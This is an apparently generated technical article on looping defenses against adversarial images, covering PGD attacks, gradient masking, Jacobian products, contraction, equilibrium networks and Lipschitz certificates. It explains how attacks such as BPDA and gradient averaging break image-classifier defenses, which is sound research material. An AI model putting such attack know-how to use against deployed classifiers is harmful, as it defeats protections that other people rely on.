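# Contractive loops and vanishing input gradients in defenses against adversarial images

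## Looping defenses and the gradients used to test them

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Ordinary neural networks have almost no resistance to such changes. Looping defenses try to fix this by running the image, or an internal representation of it, through the same computation many times before the classifier decides, usually in the hope that each pass brings it closer to the set of natural images. Researchers test these defenses mainly with attacks that use calculus to work out which pixel changes would do the most harm, but repeating a computation many times can make that calculation fail. A defense may then pass its test only because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that still exist.

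### Perturbation size and robust accuracy

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that lies within a small distance of the original x and that the classifier gives a label different from the true label of x. A common measure of distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single color value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the customary limit is 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move all 3,072 values in an image up or down by up to eight levels each. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 0.031 per value, and the Euclidean length of the combined change can reach about 1.7 because it adds up the changes to all the values.

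The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the distance. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the full details of the defense. If the defense uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but cannot predict the values drawn. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a black-box attacker as one who observes only inputs and outputs.

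Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. It can overstate a defense's strength, because the attack may miss some adversarial examples, but it cannot understate it. Many researchers therefore report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles scores for 98 CIFAR-10 models trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 8/255, their robust accuracy averaged 53.44%, and the best model reached 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized network without adversarial training. That result used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defenses, so it is not strictly comparable with the 75.28%.

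*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small human study in which people labeled about 90% of AutoAttack images correctly, because roughly one in ten no longer fit its original label. A defense with accuracy well above 90% at this perturbation size is therefore somewhat suspect.

### The attack step

Most white-box tests rest on projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label y. The input gradient ∇ₓL lists the derivatives of this loss, one for each color value of the image. PGD repeats the step

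xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ) )

where α is the step size, the sign function turns every derivative into +1 or −1 (or 0, if the derivative is exactly 0), and Π moves any value that has overshot the limit back to it. With α = 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a color value whose derivative keeps its sign reaches the limit after four steps. A single step of the full size is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

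The sign function discards the gradient's size, so derivatives of 0.000001 and 1,000 produce the same step. A defense that shrinks the whole gradient a millionfold therefore leaves the path of PGD unchanged, as long as every derivative keeps its sign and none rounds to zero. But an attack that moved along the raw gradient with a fixed step size would hardly leave the starting image. This makes the choice between sign and raw gradient important for a loop, though Mucsányi and colleagues treat it as a matter of habit, which it may be for ordinary networks.

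Mądry and colleagues argued for trusting PGD after restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture held up on their own CIFAR-10 network, for which they had reported 46% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues, who set out to break published defenses, list it at 47%. But this evidence comes from networks whose gradients are useful to an attacker. Where they aren't, all gradient-only attacks can fail together, so their agreement is weak evidence of robustness.

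### What a looping defense computes

A looping defense applies a map T to an image K times, then passes the result to a classifier c. It starts from the input image z₀ = x, computes zₖ₊₁ = T(zₖ) at each step, and outputs c(z_K). Some loops read the original image again at every step, so that zₖ₊₁ = T(zₖ, x), which is called input injection. In other designs, T changes somewhat from step to step.

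Several different lines of research fit this description. Projection defenses such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN search for a nearby image that a generative model can produce or to which it assigns high probability, then classify that image. Diffusion purifiers follow the method of *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which adds random noise to the image and then runs a diffusion model's denoising process step by step. The noise must be strong enough to drown out the perturbation without destroying the object, a trade-off that *NADD* (2026) tries to improve. Energy-based purifiers repeatedly adjust the image to reduce a learned function that has low values on natural images.

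Other loops run inside the network. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) introduced the feedback network CNN-F. Its generative path reconstructs image features from the current guess at the label, and the network then classifies again from the corrected features. In predictive-coding networks, which apply a related idea from neuroscience, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and adjusts itself to reduce the error, while the input image stays fixed. Equilibrium networks repeat a single layer, feeding in the input x each time, until the output stops changing, that is, until z* = f(z*, x). A numerical solver usually finds this end point.

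There is some direct evidence that such loops clean images. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added predictive-coding feedback to two image classifiers and fed them noisy photographs. Over successive passes, the classifiers' internal representations moved closer to those of the clean photographs, although the feedback connections had been trained only on clean images. But the noise was random, and an adversarial perturbation is a much harder case because a white-box attacker chooses it with full knowledge of the loop.

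### Jacobians, singular values and contraction

Following a small change through a loop requires the Jacobian of T, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For a two-pixel image, T could be the map T(x) = Ax + b, where b is constant and A has the rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). Each new pixel is half its old value plus 0.3 times its neighbor's old value, plus a constant. The Jacobian of this map is A at every point.

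Brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises both outputs by 0.08. Brightening one pixel by 0.1 and darkening the other by 0.1 raises one output by only 0.02 and lowers the other by the same amount. The factors 0.8 and 0.2 are the singular values of A, the factors by which it scales changes along its principal directions. Every other change shrinks by a factor between these two. For example, brightening only the first pixel by 0.1 changes the outputs by 0.05 and 0.03, a change of length about 0.058. The largest singular value, here 0.8, is the spectral norm of A.

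The Lipschitz constant of a map is the smallest number L such that any two outputs are at most L times as far apart as their inputs. For this T it is 0.8. A map with a Lipschitz constant below 1 is a contraction, and the constant is then a contraction factor. In a real network the Jacobian differs from image to image, and the Lipschitz constant depends on its largest spectral norm anywhere in the input space. Small singular values at a thousand test images do not establish that a loop is a contraction, because the map may stretch distances at points that were not measured.

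By the chain rule, the gradient at the input of T is the gradient at its output multiplied by the transpose of the Jacobian. If the loss has the gradient (1, −0.5) at the output, its gradient at the input is (0.35, 0.05), which is less than a third as long and has the opposite sign in the second entry. Brightening the second input pixel raises the loss because part of the added brightness reaches the first output, where it raises the loss by more than the part reaching the second output lowers it. An attacker who ignored T and followed (1, −0.5) would therefore move the second pixel in the wrong direction. Differentiating through the whole loop means doing this multiplication K times.

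### Gradient masking

A defense causes gradient masking when it lacks useful gradients for finding adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the defense's design, and they distinguish three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defense contains a step that has no useful derivative, or because the arithmetic is unstable. Athalye and colleagues give the example of thermometer encoding, which turns every color value into a string of ones and zeros. A CIFAR-10 network with this encoding kept 50% robust accuracy against an attack that the encoding's designers had built for it. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This attack reduced accuracy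 to 0%.

A defense that uses randomness has stochastic gradients. The gradient from a single run reflects one random draw and may mislead on the next. One defense randomly rescaled and padded the image, and it kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack. An attack that averaged the gradient over many draws reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computation, usually in a defense that feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. Such a loop, when unrolled, is an extremely deep network, and the derivative through it can shrink toward zero or grow without bound. This is the typical risk of looping defenses, but they can also have the other two problems: a diffusion purifier adds random noise, and CNN-F contains activation steps without proper derivatives. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning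 conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

Gradient masking can occur without a loop, or even a defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an ordinary 20-layer network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative gradient attack with no effective limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed, so the fault lay with the attack's gradients. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports the opposite, mildly reassuring result that the full AutoAttack suite, which includes a gradient-free search, broke no images beyond those its two PGD variants had already broken.

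### Two explanations for a failed attack

PGD can fail on an image either because no image within the allowed distance fools the classifier or because such images exist but the gradient did not lead to one. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that breaking the gradients does not guarantee safety, because a classifier is safe only if the allowed set contains no adversarial image.

Looping defenses make it unusually hard to tell whether a small input gradient means that the defense works or only that it makes gradient-based attacks fail. If the loop's update T is a contraction, it shrinks the attacker's perturbation at each pass. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposes of the same Jacobian matrices, so the gradient shrinks too. A tiny input gradient is therefore expected in both cases, and telling them apart requires other measurements.

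The measured robustness of CNN-F depends on which gradient the attack uses. Huang and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, once with the gradient through the entire unrolled loop and once with the gradient of the first pass only. When the network averaged its class scores over all passes, it kept 55.0% accuracy under the whole-loop attack and 48.7% under the first-pass attack. An ordinary network of the same type scored 42.3%, so feedback seemed to add almost 13 points under the whole-loop attack but only about half that under the first-pass attack. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the whole-loop attack to the depth of the unrolled network and the approximate derivatives of its activation steps. The approximation seems the likelier cause, since this network was trained with only two iterations.

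Some of the apparent robustness of equilibrium networks also came from a misdirected gradient, but some of it was real. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) found that intermediate states of the loop always looked more robust than the final state under ready-made PGD. The standard gradient for these networks depends only on the end point and bypasses the states the solver passed through, so the attack did not target those states. Yang and colleagues then built attacks from estimated gradients at the intermediate states. Under these stronger tests, adversarially trained equilibrium networks still matched or beat ordinary networks of similar size.

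## How repeated contraction shrinks the input gradient

The simplest looping defense uses the image only as the starting state. A change to a pixel can then affect the classifier's decision only if it persists through all K applications of the map T, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel contains one factor for each application.

### The product of Jacobians

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the loop's output z_K, and let Jₖ be the Jacobian of T at the state zₖ. Applying the chain rule at each of the K steps, beginning with the last, gives the input gradient

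∇ₓL = J₀ᵀ J₁ᵀ ⋯ J_{K−1}ᵀ g

A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most its spectral norm, written ‖J‖, and a matrix and its transpose have the same norm. Therefore

‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ ‖J₀‖ · ‖J₁‖ ⋯ ‖J_{K−1}‖ · ‖g‖ ≤ q^K · ‖g‖

where the last part holds if T is a contraction with factor q, since none of its Jacobians can then have a norm above q. This bound falls exponentially with the loop count. With q = 0.9, fifty steps reduce it to about 0.005 of ‖g‖. With q = 0.5, they reduce it to about 10⁻¹⁵, small enough for rounding to become a concern.

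In the earlier two-pixel map T(x) = Ax + b, repeated contraction changes the gradient's direction as well as its length. The gradient (1, −0.5) is the sum of a shared part (0.25, 0.25), which A multiplies by 0.8 at each step, and an opposed part (0.75, −0.75), which A multiplies by 0.2. After ten steps, the opposed part has almost disappeared, and both entries of the gradient are about 0.027. The gradient is about thirty times shorter and points in the direction that A shrinks least. Nearly every other starting gradient would end up along the same line. This is still the correct gradient, because ten steps remove almost all of the contrast between the two pixels, leaving only their overall brightness to affect the loss.

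The same bound applies to the images, so two images at distance d end up at most q^K · d apart. With q = 0.9, fifty steps reduce even the longest perturbation allowed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to a Euclidean length of at most about 0.009. This reduction alone does not show that the defense works.

The classifier can undo the shrinking. Suppose T moves every image a tenth of the way toward some fixed image a. After fifty steps, z₅₀ − a = 0.0052 · (x − a). A classifier that first multiplies z₅₀ − a by 194 recovers the original image and has the same adversarial examples as it would without the loop. Its gradient g is also 194 times as large, which cancels the shrinking in the product. Training a classifier on the loop's outputs would push it toward such amplification, because it must separate classes whose images are now very close together. The factor q^K therefore limits only the loop's contribution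 to the input gradient, and a small value is not evidence of robustness unless ‖g‖ also stays moderate.

### Norms and eigenvalues

The bound can also be far too pessimistic about how fast the gradient shrinks. Let B be the matrix with the rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5). Both of its eigenvalues are 0.5, so its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, is 0.5. Its spectral norm is about 5.05, because a change to the second pixel produces a change five times as large in the first. The power B^K has 0.5^K on its diagonal and 10K · 0.5^K in its upper right corner, so its norm first stays high and then collapses:

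| Steps K | Norm of B^K | Spectral radius to the power K | Bound from the norm of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | 0.5 | 5.05 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 0.25 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.031 | about 3,300 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.016 | about 17,000 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.00098 | about 10⁷ |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10³⁵ |

A loop that applies B two to five times can make the input gradient longer than it would be without a loop, although the eigenvalues suggest strong shrinking. The loop shortens every gradient only if it applies B at least six times. After fifty steps, the product of norms is useless as a bound, and the spectral radius gives a roughly correct estimate of the shrinkage, though it is still off by a factor of 500.

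B is not a contraction in ordinary Euclidean distance, but it is one if changes to the second pixel count 100 times as heavily, which brings its norm down to about 0.53. The choice of distance doesn't affect the long-run outcome, but it matters in a short loop, because the attacker's limit applies to the actual pixel values and the early growth helps the attacker.

The spectral radius is a reliable guide to shrinkage only when the same matrix is applied at every step. B and its transpose both have a spectral radius of 0.5, but alternating them stretches one direction by a factor of about 25.5 every two steps. The Jacobian of a neural network changes from state to state, so small eigenvalues at each step do not guarantee a small product. The product is guaranteed to shrink toward zero as steps are added if every Jacobian has a norm below a fixed q < 1.

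Eigenvalues become informative again once the loop has almost converged, because the Jacobian then hardly changes between steps. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) prove more generally, in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, that if a loop converges to a stable fixed point, where all eigenvalues of the Jacobian are below 1 in absolute value, the Jacobian of the whole loop shrinks to zero exponentially as the number of steps grows. This holds for every starting point that leads to the fixed point, and the same is true of stable repeating cycles. Contraction everywhere is therefore sufficient for a vanishing gradient but not necessary, because T may stretch distances along the way as long as the loop converges to a stable end point and runs for enough steps. They also show that if the loop is chaotic, the Jacobian of the whole loop explodes for almost every starting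 point drawn into the chaotic region.

### The same product in recurrent networks

This analysis is much older than looping defenses. A recurrent network reads a sequence by updating an internal state with the same map at every step, and training it requires derivatives through all of these steps. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) studied networks that have to remember something from the start of a sequence. They found that if a network's memory is stable enough to resist noise in later inputs, the derivative of its current state with respect to its initial state decreases exponentially with time, so gradient descent can't train the network efficiently.

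One of their experiments closely resembles an attack on a looping defense. They used a single neuron that feeds its output back to itself and can store one bit as the sign of its activation. Gradient descent adjusted only the first few inputs, random noise followed, and the output at the end of the sequence had to come close to 0.8 or −0.8. Suitable inputs exist, since a strong enough push at the start fixes the sign, but gradient descent found them less often as the sequence grew longer. With their feedback weight of 1.25, a noise-free neuron settles at about 0.71 or −0.71. At either value, each step multiplies the derivative by about 0.62, so twenty steps shrink it to roughly 0.00007 of its original size.

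So gradient descent can miss a solution that exists because the loop is long. But the experiment probably exaggerates the problem for modern attacks, because Bengio and colleagues used the raw gradient, whereas PGD usually uses only its sign.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio derived the bound for a standard recurrent network in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012). The Jacobian of a single step is the product of the transposed weight matrix and a diagonal matrix of activation derivatives. Its norm is at most the norm of the weight matrix times the largest activation derivative, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. With sigmoid activations, gradients vanish whenever the spectral norm of the weight matrix is below 4, so a loop can be contractive even if its weight matrix alone stretches some distances almost fourfold.

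The 2012 text states this condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue, which is correct for a linear network. But the proof for nonlinear networks requires the norm, and the matrix B above violates the inequality that the proof relies on. Pascanu and colleagues use the largest singular value instead in the 2013 conference version. This distinction is easy to miss in claims that a defense is contractive because its eigenvalues are small.

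Attacking a loop is in one way harder than training a recurrent network. The network's weights act at every step, so their gradient is a sum over paths of different lengths. El Hihi and Bengio explain in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* that the short paths dominate this sum. Training still makes progress, but it tends to miss dependencies across long stretches of time. To fix this, they added connections that skip many steps. An image that enters a loop only at the start has no short path to the output, so its whole gradient must pass through all K Jacobians. Input injection changes this by giving the image a new path at every step.

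### Why a useful loop cannot contract everywhere

The fixed-point theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922 sets a limit to how much contraction a defense can use. If T is a contraction that maps the space of images into itself, it has exactly one fixed point z*, and the loop converges to it from every starting image. There cannot be two fixed points, because T would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are. The distance to z* falls at least as fast as the gradient bound:

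‖z_K − z*‖ ≤ q^K · ‖x − z*‖

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55.4 apart in Euclidean distance, which is the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. With q = 0.9, any two images, even photographs of a frog and a truck, are within 0.29 of each other after fifty steps and within 0.0015 after a hundred.

If the classifier stays fixed while K grows, its scores for every image approach its scores for z*. Unless z* lies exactly on a decision boundary, all images eventually get the same label. The CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of images in its ten classes, so accuracy on it is then 10%. Attacks can't change the label, so robust accuracy is also 10%. A classifier that rescales its input can delay this, but after 200 steps with q = 0.9 it would have to amplify differences more than a billionfold, which is beyond the precision of ordinary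 32-bit arithmetic.

Pascanu and colleagues describe how training can produce the same regime. A penalty that keeps a recurrent network's weights small can make all its states converge to a single point. The gradient can then no longer explode, but any information put into the network dies out exponentially.

A useful looping defense has to avoid contracting all images to the same end point. It can contract only in some directions, removing changes that lead away from the set of natural images while preserving differences within that set. It can contract within separate regions, so that different images reach different end points. Or it can limit the total contraction by stopping early or making later steps weaker.

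Stopping early is simple to analyze, since q^K is not small when K is small. Weakening the steps is harder to analyze, because infinitely many factors below 1 can have a product above zero. For factors strictly between 0 and 1, this happens exactly when their shortfalls from 1 have a finite sum. For example, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on multiply to zero, while 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, whose shortfalls are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, multiply to 1/2. Banach's theorem does not cover loops whose factors have a product above zero, because it requires one factor q < 1 that bounds every step.

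### A long loop whose gradient survives

Denoising is a realistic example. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) works through the case in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) in many dimensions. Noise of standard deviation T (here a number, not the loop's map) corrupts a data point, and a loop of L steps removes the noise. Step ℓ handles the noise level t = ℓT/L, counting down from ℓ = L to ℓ = 1. Each step averages the current state, with weight 1 − 1/ℓ, and the best possible estimate of the clean data point, with weight 1/ℓ.

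In a direction where the data have variance λ, the best estimate multiplies the deviation from the mean by λ/(λ + t²). It trusts the observation where the data vary much more than the noise, and otherwise stays close to the mean. Step ℓ therefore multiplies the deviation by

(1 − 1/ℓ) + (1/ℓ) · λ/(λ + t²) = 1 − ℓT²/(λL² + ℓ²T²)

For λ > 0, all of these factors lie strictly between 0 and 1, so their product shrinks with each step. Buchanan and colleagues' plots for several variances show the products leveling off above zero, so even a thousand steps do not eliminate the input gradient in these cases. If the loop were a true contraction toward the mean, it would send every sample there, and the method would be useless for generating data.

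Calculus gives the limit. Write Δt = T/L for the difference between neighboring noise levels. The shortfall of step ℓ from 1 is then t · Δt/(λ + t²). Doubling the number of steps roughly halves each shortfall, so the logarithm of a factor approaches minus its shortfall, and the sum of the shortfalls approaches an integral:

∫₀ᵀ t/(λ + t²) dt = ½ · ln((λ + T²)/λ)

The product is the exponential of minus this integral, so as L grows it approaches

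√( λ/(λ + T²) )

For T = 1, the limit is about 0.71 if λ = 1 and about 0.10 if λ = 0.01. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) solve the corresponding continuous-time process in *On the universal structure in deterministic generative diffusion*, and their solution gives the same factor when the noise level reaches zero.

| Variance λ, with T = 1 | One step | Ten steps | Limit of many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
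| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.066 | 0.0995 |

Using more steps makes the gradient larger here, whereas with a fixed contraction factor it would make the gradient smaller. In the low-variance direction, a long loop passes on ten times as much of the gradient as a single denoising step. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to whether a gradient vanishes, unless one also knows how it affects each step's contraction. If PGD failed against this loop with λ = 1, a vanishing product of contraction factors could not be the reason, because the loop keeps 71% of the gradient in the low-variance direction.

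In a direction where the data do not vary, λ is 0 and the last step multiplies the deviation by zero. The loop completely removes any perturbation in that direction, so the gradient in that direction is also zero. The zero gradient is accurate here because the perturbation has no effect on the output.

Many diffusion models also multiply the image by a number α below 1 before adding noise of standard deviation σ, with α² + σ² = 1. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that the remaining steps in such a model multiply a perturbation to the noisy state by √(λ/(σ² + λα²)). When λ is above 1, this factor is also above 1, so the denoising loop amplifies the perturbation. But a change to the original image is first multiplied by α, so the combined factor is √(λ/(λ + σ²/α²)), which is always below 1. This is the earlier formula with T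 = σ/α. A Jacobian measured from the noisy state can therefore show amplification even when the whole purifier shrinks every change to the image.

Real images are not Gaussian, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. Chen and colleagues compared the Gaussian solution with the paths that a real image diffusion model takes from noise to image. The Gaussian solution's error was 56% of that of a straight-line reference path, and 11% when they allowed a rotation to align the paths. The Gaussian model thus reproduces the shape of the paths much better than their directions, and an input gradient depends on directions.

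The Gaussian case also leaves out multiple clusters, which matter for classification. Buchanan and colleagues give a minimal example with two clusters, where every data point is either −1 or +1. At noise level t, the best estimate of the clean value from a noisy value x is tanh(x/t²), which has a slope of 1/t² at the midpoint, x = 0. When t is 0.5 the slope is 4, so denoising moves nearby points on opposite sides of the midpoint farther apart.

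## Loops that read the image again at every step

A loop that takes in the image only at the start cannot contract everywhere for many steps and still distinguish images of different classes. Input injection removes this conflict by feeding the image x into every step, so the update becomes zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ; x). If the update is strongly contractive in the state z, Banach's theorem applies to each image separately, and all starting states converge to the same end point for a given image. Different images can still have different end points, and generally do, so accuracy need not fall to chance as the loop count grows and the input gradient need not vanish.

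### The gradient as a sum over steps

A change to the image affects the next state in two ways: through the old state, which already depends on the image, and directly. Let Jₖ be the Jacobian of f with respect to the state at step k, Bₖ its Jacobian with respect to the image, and Dₖ the derivative of zₖ with respect to the image. The chain rule gives

Dₖ₊₁ = Jₖ Dₖ + Bₖ

If the loop starts from a fixed state such as zero, D₀ is 0, and applying this rule K times gives

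D_K = B_{K−1} + J_{K−1} B_{K−2} + J_{K−1} J_{K−2} B_{K−3} + ⋯ + J_{K−1} ⋯ J₁ B₀

The input gradient is a sum with one term for each reading of the image. If every state Jacobian has a norm of at most ρ < 1, a reading j steps before the last one contributes at most ρʲ times the norm of its image Jacobian, so the early terms vanish, as the whole gradient does in a loop without injection. But the last term, B_{K−1}, has no shrinking factor. A loop that starts from the image itself has one more term, the product of all K state Jacobians, which also vanishes.

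As the loop converges, the Jacobians settle at fixed matrices J and B, and the sum approaches a geometric series:

(I + J + J² + J³ + ⋯) B = (I − J)⁻¹ B

The simplest example is zₖ₊₁ = 0.5zₖ + x, where all quantities are single numbers. Its end point is 2x, because 0.5 · 2x + x = 2x, so the derivative tends to 2. Without the injected x, the same contraction factor drives the derivative to zero:

| Steps K | Derivative for zₖ₊₁ = 0.5zₖ, starting from x | Derivative for zₖ₊₁ = 0.5zₖ + x, starting from 0 |
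|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 1.998 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 |

The last two readings contribute 1.5 of the final 2. An attacker can therefore approximate the gradient of a long contractive loop by backpropagating through only the last steps. With ρ = 0.9, the last 44 steps are enough to reduce the worst-case error to 1% of the largest possible derivative.

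Injection also makes temporary growth permanent. Suppose the state Jacobian J is the earlier matrix with rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5), and the loop reads a two-pixel image x at every step, so that zₖ₊₁ = Jzₖ + x. The Jacobian of the end point with respect to the image is then (I − J)⁻¹, which has rows (2, 20) and (0, 2). Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 therefore moves the first entry of the end point by 0.2. A long loop without injection would erase this change.

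### The implicit gradient formula

When a numerical solver finds the end point, as in most equilibrium networks, there is no natural sum over steps, but the same limit follows from differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*; x). This gives D = JD + B, and therefore D = (I − J)⁻¹B. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the end point, the input gradient is

∇ₓL = Bᵀ (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹ g

In practice, a second solver avoids inverting this large matrix by finding the vector u for which u = Jᵀu + g. Multiplying u by Bᵀ then gives the input gradient. This saves a lot of memory because the computer needs to store only the end point, not the states that led to it.

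The formula's one condition that matters for attacks is that z* must satisfy z* = f(z*; x). If the forward solver stops too early, the formula still returns a vector, but not the gradient of the network's output. Even when z* is correct, the gradient is inaccurate if the backward solver stops too early.

A common shortcut is to run a few more steps of the update from the end point and backpropagate through only those steps, often in a damped form that mixes the old state with the new one. For zₖ₊₁ = 0.5zₖ + x, five such steps with equal mixing give a derivative of about 1.53 instead of the correct value, 2. The sign is still right in this one-dimensional example, so an attack that uses only the sign is unaffected, but with thousands of pixels the dropped terms can change some signs.

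### How far the end point can move

Contraction also limits how much an attacker can do to the end point. Suppose that f contracts by a factor ρ in its state for every image, and let ‖B‖ now stand for the largest norm of its image Jacobian anywhere. Two images x and x′ have end points z and z′, and changing first the state and then the image gives

‖z − z′‖ = ‖f(z; x) − f(z′; x′)‖ ≤ ρ · ‖z − z′‖ + ‖B‖ · ‖x − x′‖

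Moving the first term on the right to the left side and dividing by 1 − ρ gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖B‖ / (1 − ρ) · ‖x − x′‖

This bound is exact for the loop 0.5z + x, where it gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. It rises to 10‖B‖ for ρ = 0.9 and to 100‖B‖ for ρ = 0.99, so a slowly contracting loop may amplify a perturbation a hundredfold. It never falls below ‖B‖, however strongly the loop contracts. Protection therefore requires a small ‖B‖ and a ρ well below 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, and running more of them doesn't help once the loop has converged.

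The contraction factor doesn't depend on the direction of the feedback, so the bound can be too pessimistic. The update −0.5z + x has the same factor of 0.5, but its end point is x/1.5, so its derivative is only 0.67. The update −3z + x isn't a contraction, and repeating it from zero gives x, −2x, 7x, −20x and so on. Yet it has a single fixed point, x/4, with a derivative of 0.25. Averaging the new and old states at each step, with weights of 1/4 and 3/4, reaches this point in one step.

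*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) builds a class of networks on this observation. Their update is z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where σ is an activation function such as ReLU. The symmetric part of I − W must have no eigenvalue below some number μ > 0. W can then have a very large norm, as long as its strong feedback is negative. Winston and Kolter construct W from freely chosen matrices so that every choice meets the condition, which therefore holds throughout training. The network then has exactly one end point for each image, suitable solvers always reach it, and the implicit gradient always exists.

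Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, showed that μ also limits the network's sensitivity. When the image changes, the end point moves at most ‖U‖/μ times as far as the image did. For −3z + x, μ is 4 and the bound is 1/4, which is exact. Bounds for ordinary deep networks usually get much weaker with every layer. This bound contains no depth term, although an equilibrium network is in a sense infinitely deep.

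### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

A limit on how far the end point moves becomes a guarantee about the label once it covers the final class scores too. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the map from the image to all class scores before softmax, measured in Euclidean distance. The difference between two scores can change at most √2 · L times as fast as the image, because an attacker gains most by lowering one score and raising the other by the same amount. If the logit margin is m, no perturbation shorter than

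m / (√2 · L)

can change the label. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses this radius both to certify networks and to train them for larger certificates.

With a margin m of 2, the certified radius is 1.41 for L = 1, 0.14 for L = 10 and 0.014 for L = 100. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both m and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) therefore states that a large margin is evidence of robustness only if L is known and small. It also describes the opposite failure, in which a network with L = 1 is trained without regard to the margin and its certificates are valid but have radii close to zero.

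The certificate is the strongest case for contraction as real protection, because it covers every image within its radius whether or not an attack can find a useful gradient. For example, let a loop with a saturated activation be z = tanh(0.5z + 10x), with class scores z and −z. At x = 1, z is almost exactly 1, the margin is about 2, and the derivative of z is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Extrapolating from this gradient would suggest that x has to move by about thirty million before the label changes, but the label changes at x = 0. The certificate must allow for the steepest slope anywhere, which gives L ≈ 28 and a radius of 0.05. This radius is valid but conservative, since it is a twentieth of the actual distance to the label change.

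*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) avoids some of this caution by bounding the difference between each pair of scores directly instead of using √2 · L for all of them. This and a better way of combining the layers made its Lipschitz estimates almost ten times smaller than the naive ones.

The choice of distance matters even more. A perturbation of 8/255 to every color value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a Euclidean certificate with L = 1 covers it only if the margin is at least 2.46. In *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021) derived a certificate that measures a perturbation by its largest change to any value. Each score can then change by at most L times the perturbation size, where L is now the Lipschitz constant for this distance, so the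 radius is m/(2L). Their certificates on CIFAR-10 were better than those of a monotone network, but the comparison favors their method because they had to convert the monotone network's Euclidean bound, which multiplied it by about 55.

### What the certified networks achieve

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, let the designer choose L before training. They also relaxed Winston and Kolter's condition by letting each entry of the state have its own weight in the distance between states. The relaxed condition allows the matrix with rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5), which the original excludes.

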